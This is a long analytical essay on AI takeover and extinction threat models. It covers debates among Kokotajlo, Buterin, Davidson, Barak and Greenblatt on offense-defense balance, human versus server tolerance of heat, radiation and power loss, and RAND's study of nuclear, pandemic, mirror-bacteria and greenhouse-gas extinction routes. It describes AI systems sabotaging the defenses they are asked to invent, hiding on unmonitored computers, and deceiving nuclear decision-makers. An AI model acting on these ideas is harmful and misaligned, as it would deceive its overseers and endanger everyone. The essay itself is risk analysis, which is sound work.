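Kokotajlo (2025), replying in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that an aligned rival could block any particular attack, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But in the scenario, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, and the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors well before the attack, so no second-strongest AI would be on people's side to install the filters. Another commenter, abramdemski, pointed out that the AI systems inventing the defenses would belong to the coalition planning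 the attack, so they could fail to invent the important ones or supply bad versions.

Tom Davidson, also in the discussion, thought such sabotage might give the AI away. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the evidence meant. Outsiders already disagree about which reforms an AI company should adopt to limit its own power, he said, so a company can ignore the best ones without attracting much suspicion. The check would also miss any defense that only the AI could think of.

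They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo thought that aligned AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Davidson replied that a takeover and a defense would both need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so six months would matter little. His reply works better for an attack by a robot army than for a plague, which needs far less equipment than fitting out the world's buildings to defend against it.

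Kokotajlo also distinguished surviving the first attack from winning the war. France might keep its power grid safe from superintelligent hackers and still lose to a robot army built by the United States and China. So partial protection would deter an AI that needed a quick victory, but perhaps not one that could fight a long war.

Competition among several unaligned AI systems might help people. Lukas Finnveden expected the systems to cooperate instead, overthrowing humanity and dividing the gains. Davidson answered that people could offer one of them a reward for exposing the others, and that courts and contracts would make this offer more believable than the systems' promises to one another. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor check that it was genuine.

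Buterin's argument is therefore strong if people have at least one trustworthy AI not far behind the leader, and much weaker if they don't.

### Five thousand experts against fifty

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued that the danger from an unaligned AI depends on how its power compares with everyone else's. His example in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) was North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but today is poor and isolated. Barak proposed using computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and comparing how much of it serves attackers with how much serves defenders. He expected the world to stay about as safe as it is now if defenders keep a large enough lead. He accepted that people would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy them.

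Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that people could potentially win a war even against an AI substantially more capable than they are. But he thought attackers might have a very large advantage in some areas, such as mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. He guessed that about 50 experts trying to cause as much damage as possible could use them to kill most of humanity if nobody stopped them.

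One reader replied that mirror bacteria would be too hard to build and that defenders would eventually find a way to counter them. Barak said he knew little about the bacteria, but wrote that defenders would have a good chance if 50 experts were trying to cause harm and 5,000 were trying to foresee it and prepare. He also thought that killing 99% of people might take at least ten times as much effort as killing 90%.

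Greenblatt asked what the defenders would do if most large plants died. Antibiotics might keep people alive for a while, but someone would have to engineer plants with new immune systems and grow enough of them to prevent the collapse of agriculture. He thought it plausible that defenders would need more than 5,000 experts to keep deaths below 30%, which would give the attackers an advantage greater than 100 to 1. Barak had suggested that governments could keep people at home and hand out masks while scientists worked on a solution. Greenblatt said such measures would do little good against this threat and might do harm.

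The figures on both sides are guesses. Barak said he was not a biology expert and wasn't sure intelligence was what limited either side. That doubt weakens his comparison, because 5,000 experts might design a resistant crop quickly but still have to wait for it to grow.

Greenblatt thought it might be fairly easy for US intelligence agencies to stop such a project if they tried. He found the prospect of a few survivors less reassuring. Suppose an AI holds 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its opponents. The remaining 0.05% would have about half as much as the AI, which could then outgrow them.

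Another commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* objected that Barak's argument required defenders to succeed many times in quick succession. Superintelligent AI might fit a century of technological progress into five years, producing many lethal technologies, and a single failure could be catastrophic. The commenter added that a defense can be possible in principle but out of reach at the time, as deflecting an asteroid would have been in 1825. Barak answered that he was assuming defenders would be completely dominant, more like the United States against North Korea than against Russia.

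Even a large lead for defensive AI has limits. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) point out that defensive AI has to obey the law and hostile AI doesn't. They divide defense into areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure. An attacker that won decisively in one area could bring down the whole defense.

### An attacker nobody knows about

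A commenter under Christiano's essay imagined a duel between two cowboys, Bob and Fred. Bob isn't worried because he plans to copy Fred's strategy, but Fred's strategy is to shoot first, so Bob is fatally shot before he can copy it.

Another reader answered, as Christiano had, that nobody needs to watch and copy, since Bob could have thought of shooting first himself. The reader then strengthened the objection by arguing that an unaligned AI could try to wipe out humanity in a single strike. The human equivalent would be to destroy that AI with overwhelming force, but people can't do so unless they know it exists and is planning to attack. An AI whose opponents hold 99% of the world's resources has a strong reason to hide.

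This objection also applies to Christiano's point about majorities, since nobody can stop a minority they haven't noticed. It holds even if aligned AI is as intelligent as the attacker. The commenter claimed that, with current technology, a hidden group with 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of success, but gave no calculation. Another reader thought Christiano had already covered the problem under human fragility, recklessness and people's other preferences. But none of those entries deals with secrecy, and the kind of threat he described under fragility has to be announced.

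Some defenses work without any knowledge of the attacker, as an air filter does against germs. Buterin recommended "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves", meaning that people should make themselves harder to harm instead of relying on universal surveillance to find every threat. Kokotajlo also preferred armor where it was possible, but noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thought superintelligence was similar, so people must ensure that the most powerful AI systems are aligned.

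Barak considers detecting attackers more important than preventing attacks. He quoted a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that an alarm, not a lock, keeps a house from being burglarized. A person seeking dangerous help from an AI needs to get past its refusals only once, but has to escape notice on every request if someone is monitoring. Monitoring loses this advantage if the attacker is an AI running on hidden computers that nobody monitors.

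### Warning, speed and cost

Whether people could be protected depends largely on how much warning they would get, how fast they could deploy defenses, and how much those defenses would cost per person.

People can wait for a warning before deploying a defense only if the warning leaves them enough time to deploy it. If a defense takes six months to reach everyone, a year's warning is enough, but with a week's warning the defense must already be in place. It is safest to assume that a hidden attacker will give no warning, which favors defenses that are always running.

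People would have to pay for such defenses even if no attack ever came, so the cost per person matters. At $100 per person a year, protecting eight billion people would cost $800 billion, less than 1% of the world's yearly output. At $10,000 it would cost $80 trillion, more than half of that output. A defense that a small group can afford might therefore be too expensive to provide for everyone.

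Past experience with deploying defenses is mixed. Barak noted that governments mobilized quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic and enforced harsh restrictions. In a comment on Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He said societies don't usually invest heavily in defenses against the next disaster, even after a first one. Barak's example concerns orders to change behavior, which governments can issue in days. Putting new equipment in every home takes much longer, although robots might speed it up.

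People can measure deployment speed and cost before any conflict, for instance by equipping one city. Warning time is much harder to estimate because it depends on how well an attacker could hide.

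## What bodies and computers can withstand

How much protection people need depends on what the human body can't withstand. Comparing the body with a computer requires deciding whether to count just the chip, the whole server or the entire data center. A chip is a piece of silicon in a small package. A server adds memory, drives, fans and power supplies in a metal case. A data center is a building full of servers, with its own cooling plant and a large connection to the grid.

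A radiation-hardened chip can withstand more than an ordinary server, and a server can withstand more than a data center. satsearch's *RAD750® radiation-hardened PowerPC microprocessor*, an entry in a directory of space parts, gives an operating range of −55 to 125 °C for the RAD750, a processor that BAE Systems makes for spacecraft. Manufacturers usually rate an ordinary server only for intake air between about 10 and 35 °C, because that air has to cool chips that may already be at 80 °C. A data center also needs pumps, chillers and a power line, any of which can fail even in mild weather.

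A machine fails if any essential part fails, so each additional essential part lowers its chance of survival. Sinclair and Dyer (2013), in *Radiation Effects and COTS Parts in SmallSats*, a paper on using ordinary commercial parts in satellites, imagined a camera with ten kinds of chip, each with a 90% chance of tolerating a mission's radiation. The camera's chance is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The body has a similar weakness, since losing one vital tissue can kill a person whose other organs still work.

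### Heat

A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat and must lose it through the skin, which stays near 35 °C. In air hotter than that, only evaporating sweat can cool the body, and humid air slows evaporation. The wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity, and is roughly what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth shows in moving air.

The best-known limit to human survival in heat is six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, at which sweat can no longer remove the body's own heat. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* recounts that Sherwood and Huber proposed this limit on theoretical grounds. The limit describes an unusually favorable case, since according to *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate*, it holds for an average-sized adult who is completely sedentary, unclothed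 and as used to heat as anyone can be.

*Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022) found that every participant's limit was below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. In laboratory trials at Penn State, young adults did light tasks, similar to ordinary daily activity, in six combinations of heat and humidity. Researchers looked for the point at which the body could no longer balance its heat and core temperature kept climbing. The average limit was 30.55 °C in humid air and, according to Science News Explores' *Heat waves appear more life-threatening than scientists once thought*, 25 to 28 °C in hot, dry air. Dry air at 50 °C has a wet-bulb temperature of only about 25 °C, but it heats the body faster than sweating can cool it.

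A person whose core temperature is rising may still be hours from death. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) located the threshold for each of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3 °C. Each volunteer then spent up to nine hours in conditions above it, at about 33.7 °C, and up to nine hours below it, at about 30.9 °C. At the higher setting, core temperature rose continuously, and the researchers projected that it would reach 40.2 °C, a level associated with heat stroke, within 10 hours. At the lower setting it still rose, but would have taken more than 24 hours to reach that level.

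The researchers projected the time to heat stroke, since they did not let anyone reach it. The projection suggests that a person could survive an afternoon above the threshold if the night were cool, but perhaps not several such days without relief.

In chamber trials, *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found that older people reached the limits of their heat tolerance earlier than young people in every condition tested. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* used a model to estimate the limit of survival at 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for old ones, depending on the conditions. In a simulation, *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* found that a person doing very little could not keep a safe core temperature for six hours in 50 °C air at any humidity.

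Air at 35 °C and full humidity could kill a person within hours, but it would be at the edge of a server's normal range, because humidity hardly affects servers unless water condenses inside. At 50 °C both would be at risk, but the server's processor would slow down to produce less heat and, if that wasn't enough, switch itself off, usually without damage.

A data center is more sensitive to a loss of cooling, because its servers are the main source of heat. One megawatt of servers in a hall with 5,000 cubic meters of air would warm that air by about 10 °C a minute if nothing else absorbed the heat. Racks, walls and chilled water slow the rise, but operators may still have only minutes to respond. Many data centers also cool themselves by evaporating water, which, like sweating, works less well as the wet-bulb temperature rises.

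On July 19, 2022, when temperatures in England passed 40 °C for the first time on record, cooling failures forced Google and Oracle to shut down equipment in London data centers. They had it running again within about a day. That summer's heat waves also brought roughly 3,000 excess deaths in England, mostly among old people.

### One dose of radiation, a person and a chip

The largest gap in the other direction is in tolerance of radiation. Physicists measure the energy that radiation deposits in a material in grays (Gy). Most engineers use the rad, and one gray equals 100 rad. *Acute Radiation Syndrome*, a fact sheet for doctors from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that when the whole body is exposed within minutes, some people die after 1.2 Gy, about 2.5 to 5 Gy kills half of people within 60 days, and about 10 Gy kills everyone.

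Radiation does its worst damage to the DNA of cells that divide quickly. At these doses it destroys bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so the patient dies weeks later from infection or bleeding. Above about 10 Gy it also destroys the lining of the gut, and death usually follows within two weeks. Above about 50 Gy the circulation collapses within three days. Treatment helps at the lower end. The *Fact Sheet for Medical Providers* from REAC/TS, a US center that advises on radiation accidents, gives 3.5 to 4 Gy as the dose that kills half of healthy young adults without treatment. It lists antibiotics, supportive care and drugs that stimulate the marrow as treatments that raise that dose.

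Radiation affects computer chips in two ways. Electric charge gradually builds up in their insulating layers and eventually stops them working. A single particle can also change a stored 0 into a 1, or make a circuit freeze, without necessarily damaging the hardware. Sinclair and Dyer reported that most commercial parts tolerate 50 Gy and many tolerate 200 Gy or more, but some fail before 10 Gy, and testing is the only way to tell which.

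Manufacturers can harden chips against both effects. Sinclair and Dyer put the tolerance of hardened parts at 1,000 Gy to more than 10,000 Gy. BAE Systems' *RAD750 Component datasheet* (2025) rates the radiation-tolerant version of the RAD750 for 2,000 Gy, but that chip runs at no more than 132 million cycles a second, far slower than a phone. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) concludes that hardening is not an option for affordable AI computing in orbit, because hardened chips are costly, slower and several manufacturing generations behind.

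Google tested its Trillium TPU, an ordinary AI chip built for data centers, to study whether satellites could carry it. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a well-shielded chip in the chosen orbit would absorb about 1.5 Gy of radiation a year, or 7.5 Gy over a five-year mission.

The team put a TPU in a proton beam from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. They aimed at the underside of the chip because the heat sink on top would have blocked the beam, and they used radiation-sensitive film to confirm that protons got through. During the exposure, the chip ran memory tests, heavy arithmetic and a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

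The memory stacked beside the processor was the most sensitive to accumulated dose, and it began to show irregularities in tests after 20 Gy. Everything else kept working up to 150 Gy, the highest dose tested on any one chip, and the team saw no permanent failures from accumulated dose. Temporary errors were much more common. The chip produced a wrong result without warning about once every 0.17 Gy. In orbit, at one answer a second, that would affect about one answer in three million. The researchers considered this rate acceptable for answering questions but said its effect on training needed further study.

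At the strongest beam setting in Google's test, a person or a TPU server would receive 4 Gy in 24 seconds.

1. The person feels sick within hours, may then feel well for a week or more, and without treatment has roughly an even chance of dying within 60 days.
2. The TPU makes about 24 silent errors (4 divided by 0.17).
3. Its memory also reports about nine errors that it can't correct, since the test produced one for every 0.44 Gy.
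4. If the beam covers the rest of the server, its main processor and working memory each cause about one crash.
5. An operator restarts the machine and loads the weights again from an undamaged drive. The chip has absorbed a fifth of the dose at which its memory tests became irregular, and it goes back to work.

At 10 Gy the person would almost certainly die, and the chip would have absorbed only half of that dose. At 150 Gy the person would die within three days, while the tested chip's processor still worked.

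The comparison slightly overstates human tolerance, because the CDC gives its doses for gamma rays and warns that protons do the same harm at lower doses. But a server has hundreds of parts besides the chip, and some ordinary ones fail before 10 Gy. Google tested few chips, and Sinclair and Dyer point out that a manufacturer can change its process and make a part weaker than it was the year before. The result shows that one advanced chip tolerates far more radiation than a human body, but not that a whole data center would.

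Software can handle many of the temporary errors. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining several defenses, such as using error-correcting memory, repeating important calculations, saving progress often, and checking whether the output makes sense. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites for *Project Suncatcher* by early 2027 to test the hardware in orbit.

### Cold, thin air, thirst and hunger

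The table lists these results alongside figures for the other main stresses. Figures without a cited source are approximate, and those for computers describe ordinary equipment.

| Stress | A person | A computer |
|---|---|---|
| Humid heat | Meade and colleagues project heat stroke within 10 hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 33.7 °C | Servers are rated for intake air up to about 35 °C, and humidity matters little |
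| Cold | Hypothermia starts when core temperature falls below 35 °C, and the heart may stop below about 28 °C | Most servers keep running below their rated 10 °C; the RAD750 chip works at −55 °C |
| Thin air | Some people live at 5,100 meters; in a vacuum a person passes out in about 15 seconds | Servers are often rated to about 3,000 meters; in a vacuum they need radiators |
| No oxygen | Death within minutes | No harm |
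| No water | Death in about three days | No harm, unless the cooling system evaporates water |
| No food, or no power | Death in weeks | A server stops in hundredths of a second without a battery |
| Radiation, all at once | 2.5 to 5 Gy kills half, according to CDC | Most ordinary chips tolerate 50 Gy and hardened ones 1,000 Gy or more, according to Sinclair and Dyer |
| Immersion | Drowning within minutes | A running server short-circuits almost at once, and salt water usually ruins it |
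| Dust and corrosive air | Lung damage, usually over years | Clogged fans and corroded contacts over months or years |
| Electromagnetic pulse | No known direct injury | Surges can destroy equipment attached to long cables |
| Severe solar storm | No direct injury on the ground | Little direct harm, but the grid may fail |

Cold kills people by slowing the chemical reactions that keep them alive. As the body cools, the heart's electrical signals become irregular, and the heart eventually stops. Chips generally work better in the cold because they lose heat more easily, but cold can cause problems elsewhere in a computer. Moisture can condense on a cold circuit board when warm air returns, and cold batteries deliver less power.

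Thin air harms people because each breath contains less oxygen, and brain cells begin to die after several minutes without oxygen. Servers use air only for cooling. A fan moves less heat in thin air, so manufacturers guarantee servers only up to a certain altitude, and people can live above it. A vacuum has no air to carry heat away, so the satellites that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose would use pipes and radiators instead.

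Servers last longer without oxygen, because oxygen and moisture corrode metal. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept servers in a sealed steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen on the seabed off Scotland, and reported that they failed about one-eighth as often as similar servers on land. A person breathing that nitrogen would have lost consciousness within seconds. The steel kept out the seawater, which would have destroyed the servers.

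Thirst kills by reducing blood volume and causing the kidneys to fail. Hunger takes longer to kill because the body stores fuel. Ten kilograms of fat hold about 370 megajoules, enough to supply 100 watts for 43 days. No computer of useful size carries a comparable energy reserve.

### Where computers do worse

A server with eight advanced AI accelerators draws more than 10 kilowatts, as much as 100 resting people. If its supply stops, the charge in its power units lasts perhaps a fiftieth of a second, so the server shuts down unless another source takes over. Batteries in the building usually last minutes, while generators start. A person, by contrast, can miss a meal with little effect. Losing power doesn't harm the chip itself, which will work again when power returns.

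Water damages computers both electrically and chemically. Fresh water lets current flow where it shouldn't, though technicians can sometimes save a server by cleaning and drying it if it was off when it got wet. Seawater conducts much better, and its salt corrodes metal quickly, so a server flooded with it is usually scrap. A person can't safely drink seawater but can float in a warm sea for many hours.

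Flooding can shut down a data center without reaching its servers. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, seawater flooded the basement of a building in lower Manhattan and disabled the pumps that sent fuel to generators on the 17th floor. The servers upstairs stayed dry, and staff and customers kept them running by carrying diesel up the stairs.

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy too brief to heat a body noticeably. But long cables collect the energy like antennas and carry a surge into attached equipment. According to Power Magazine, the 1962 US test Starfish Prime knocked out 36 strings of streetlights in Hawaii, 900 miles away.

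The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit, spent three years studying the effect of such a pulse on the US transmission system. Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) says that the digital relays that protect power lines generally withstood direct exposure, but that surges arriving through the cables did more harm. EPRI concluded that a pulse could cause a regional blackout but not a national one, with minimal damage to large transformers. It expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities had installed protection against the first, fast part of the pulse.

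OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) argues that EPRI may have greatly underestimated how many relays would fail, because an official commission's tests produced different results. EPRI also didn't disclose which models it had tested. Its members deliver about 90% of US electricity, according to EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate, which gives it unusual access to the grid but also a reason to avoid alarming conclusions.

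Neither side has shown what would happen to data centers. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* says power plants, local distribution lines and telecommunications need more study. A server connected to the grid and to long network cables is exposed to the surge, but a drive in a metal box with no cables attached is probably safe, as is a person standing next to it.

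Solar storms resemble the last, slow part of such a pulse. A cloud of charged particles from the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through power lines hundreds of kilometers long and can overheat transformers or trip safety equipment. The wires in a server are far too short to pick up damaging currents this way. In March 1989, a storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for around nine hours. The Earth's magnetic field and atmosphere protected people's bodies from the storm, but a computer without backup power would have shut down.

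### Switching off and starting again

Most of these failures stop a computer without destroying it. An operator can shut a server down properly, store it for years and start it again. A stored server needs no power or cooling, tolerates a wider range of temperatures than a running one, and is safe from surges if no cables are attached. An operator who sees a heat wave or solar storm coming can therefore switch the machines off and wait.

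Computer parts can deteriorate even when unused. Flash drives slowly lose their charge, and some may lose data after a few years without power, so magnetic tape is better for long-term storage. Batteries and some other components also age. But an engineer can replace a failed part and load the AI system's weights from another drive.

Nobody can do this with a person. The nearest thing is a method surgeons use for some operations on the heart and aorta. They cool the patient to about 20 °C, so that the brain needs much less oxygen, and then stop the circulation, usually for no more than about half an hour. Reviving the patient requires a heart-lung machine and a skilled team.

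Freezing would stop the body's chemistry for much longer, but ice crystals tear tissue. Doctors prevent this in embryos, which have between a few cells and a few hundred, by adding protective chemicals and cooling them very quickly. Embryos stored this way for decades have become healthy children. In larger organs the chemicals spread unevenly, and uneven warming can crack the tissue. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota transplanted working rat kidneys after storing them at very low temperature for up to 100 days. A human body is thousands of times larger than a rat kidney and includes a brain. Some companies store the bodies of people who have died, but nobody has revived one.

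Being able to switch off helps a digital agent only if something switches it back on. A timer or a small computer with a solar panel could do that for one server, but not yet for a whole data center.

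## Whether one attack could reach every human

An attack that one human body can't withstand would kill most others too, but to wipe out humanity it would have to reach everyone. People live on every continent and share only the air, a network of contact with one another, and a food supply that depends on sunlight and a mild climate.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. An attack that killed 90% of them would leave 820 million, roughly the world's population in 1750. One that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organization RAND, suggested in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, an attack would have to kill about 99.99994% of people.

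Barak guesses that killing 99% of people would take roughly ten times as much effort as killing 90%. If every further tenfold cut in the number of survivors also took ten times more effort, killing 99.9999% would take 100,000 times as much effort as killing 90%. This rule fits an attacker who has to find people, but not one who changes the air or climate for everyone at once, because killing the last survivors would then take no extra effort.

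Who survives also matters. If an attack spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none. If it instead missed remote places, whole communities would survive, with their families, tools and knowledge of the land.

### RAND's search for a counterexample

In May 2025 Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis.

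The researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilization or the death of nearly everyone as extinction. They examined three threats that people often think could end the species: nuclear war, disease, and deliberate changes to the climate, which they called malicious geoengineering.

A study of this kind can refute its hypothesis but can't confirm it, because someone might later think of a fourth scenario. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a scenario that might kill everyone doesn't refute it unless the researchers can show that it would.

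### Nuclear war and the loss of sunlight

The nuclear scenario fell furthest short of reaching every human. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, or about one for every 12,000 square kilometers of land, an area larger than Lebanon. Even a very large warhead devastates only hundreds of square kilometers. Vermeer's team concluded that there are far too few warheads to target everyone directly or contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

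In a nuclear war, hunger would kill many more people than the explosions. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a research review, describes how smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields could rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun for years, causing crops to fail over much of the world. Scientists disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be. One team estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Another team expected less soot to form and spread, with milder effects. Even at the higher estimate, around 3 billion people would survive.

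The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, was about ten kilometers wide and offers a rough benchmark. Vermeer's team found that today's warheads could not produce as much ash as that impact, whatever their targets. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that scholars disagree about whether humans would survive even another asteroid of that size. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the risk of extinction would be high, while another researcher expects some populations to survive. A war that caused less darkness would probably leave survivors.

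This conclusion depends on the size of the arsenals. Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, told a panel covered by The Debrief that existing weapons probably couldn't cause human extinction, but that a country could plausibly build an arsenal capable of it if it wanted to. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s.

RAND also considered how an AI might start such a war. A government could give AI a role in its nuclear weapons decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons systems without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as seeing "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) notes that RAND was describing safeguards "at present",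 which could weaken if governments brought AI into the chain of command. Even if an AI did start a nuclear war, the small number of warheads would limit the damage.

In October 2026 a commission of dozens of experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet assessed 17 threats and found that two of them, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, had "extinction potential" this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that the journal's editorial called both unlikely. The commission warned that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. So distance would not protect people completely, but a famine that reached every region could still leave survivors in each.

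### Why disease is different

A warhead destroys data centers along with people, but a germ harms only what it can live in. Viruses need the machinery of living cells to copy themselves, and most dangerous bacteria feed on the body's tissues or poison them. Computer chips have no cells or tissues, so a plague could kill everyone in a city and leave its servers running until the power failed.

Germs also multiply in every person they infect. An army needs more bombs to destroy more towns, but a disease can spread to more people without the attacker making more germs. This is why disease looks like the obvious weapon for an attacker without a body.

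To cause extinction, however, a natural disease would have to infect almost everyone and then kill or sterilize almost everyone it infected. Very ill people meet fewer others, and some people's immune systems resist the disease better. As deaths mount, the survivors live farther apart and many avoid company, so chains of infection break. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

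The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. After Europeans arrived in the Americas, diseases they brought killed about 90% of the Indigenous population, according to one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Nobody there had encountered those diseases before, so people across two continents were vulnerable in the same way, and war and enslavement made the losses worse. Even so, people survived in most regions, and their descendants now number in the tens of millions.

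Engineered diseases might not have all the same limits as natural ones, which made RAND's hypothesis harder to defend. Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design an attack that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to killing everyone was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so an AI would have to find another way to kill them.

According to The Sociable, an AI trying to kill every human with a pandemic would still need human helpers or robots able to do many kinds of physical work after the pandemic had killed most of the people who keep machines running. The researchers expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down before everyone was dead. They could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out either, so by their own standard they could not reject the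 hypothesis.

Estimates of the danger vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that two specialists, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, judged the chance of extinction, mainly from an engineered germ, to be "extremely low", while Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 for the coming century. Part of the gap exists because Ord's figure includes a permanent collapse that leaves people alive. The rest comes from differences in judgment, since there is no record of past events from which to calculate either estimate.

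### Mirror-image bacteria

Isolation would be remote communities' main protection against a contagious disease. It would help much less against a germ that could also live in soil and water and infect crops. Greenblatt raised this concern about mirror-image bacteria with Barak.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. Its proteins are made of "left-handed" building blocks, and most of its important sugars are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of all these molecules. It couldn't evolve from ordinary life, so it could exist only if someone built it.

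*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries and included experts in immunology, plant disease and ecology, according to a press release from JCVI, a genetics research institute. They argued that because immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, reversed shapes might escape notice, just as a key cut in mirror image fails to turn a lock. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check also depend on these shapes, so they might not control a mirror bacterium in the wild.

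Most germs specialize in one species or a few related ones. The researchers feared that mirror bacteria could get past the defenses of people, animals and plants, and Common Dreams quotes their warning of lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of the plant and animal species, including humans". Such a microbe could threaten people and their food at the same time, so a village that turned away travelers might still be exposed through its own fields.

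The warning has weight partly because several of its authors had previously regarded building a mirror organism as a long-term scientific goal and changed their minds after analyzing the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated in 2024 that the ability to make one was at least a decade away and would take large investments.

But nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, and its reversed chemistry might also hold it back. It could digest fewer of the nutrients that ordinary life produces, so it might grow slowly or starve. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article on kz24.news, reports that British science advisers saw uncertainty in both directions, since the shapes that hide a bacterium from the immune system could also make it worse at infecting cells. Even the proposed worst case, the loss of a substantial fraction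 of species, is well short of all living things. Whether this would be a disaster for most people or for everyone depends on whether enough food plants would survive to feed isolated groups, which is still an open question.

The strongest reason for concern about mirror life is that a release might be irreversible. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research. In July 2026, according to kz24.news, RAND researchers proposed a strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life, arguing that ordinary regulation might come too late once the first organism existed.

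An attacker working for humans would have little use for a weapon that could spread to its own side's fields, but that risk would not deter an unaligned AI.

### Heating the planet

Ordinary climate change seems unlikely to kill everyone. Vermeer's team expected people to move as the world warmed, to the poles if necessary. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction very low. Others think researchers have neglected the worst cases. In one climate model, for example, very high carbon dioxide levels broke up a type of low cloud that cools the Earth, adding about 8 °C of warming, though the modelers stressed how uncertain this was.

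RAND's geoengineering scenario involved industrial gases that trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the Earth too hot for humans to live anywhere. The team wrote that this scenario "does present a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

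Releasing gas to overheat the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis because it counters each reason for confidence. A large population doesn't help, since the heat would affect a billion people in the same way as a thousand. Dispersal doesn't help if even the poles become too hot. Adaptation would need shelters and artificial cooling that lasted for centuries. And once the gas was in the air, the attacker wouldn't have to track anyone down, so killing the last survivors would take almost no extra effort.

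The researchers admitted that it was unclear how AI would help bring the scenario about, and people could in principle do the same thing without AI. An AI would have to organize chemical production on a huge scale, hide its purpose and effects, and have extinction as its goal.

Hiding the gas would be the hardest part. An industry a tenth the size of the plastics industry would need most of a decade to make that much. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported about 13,000 tonnes a year of unexplained emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas, and researchers later used measurements to trace much of it to eastern China. The RAND scenario would involve more than a thousand times as much gas a year. The Sociable describes an AI that would stockpile the gas first, which would keep it out of the atmosphere but require storing an enormous quantity.

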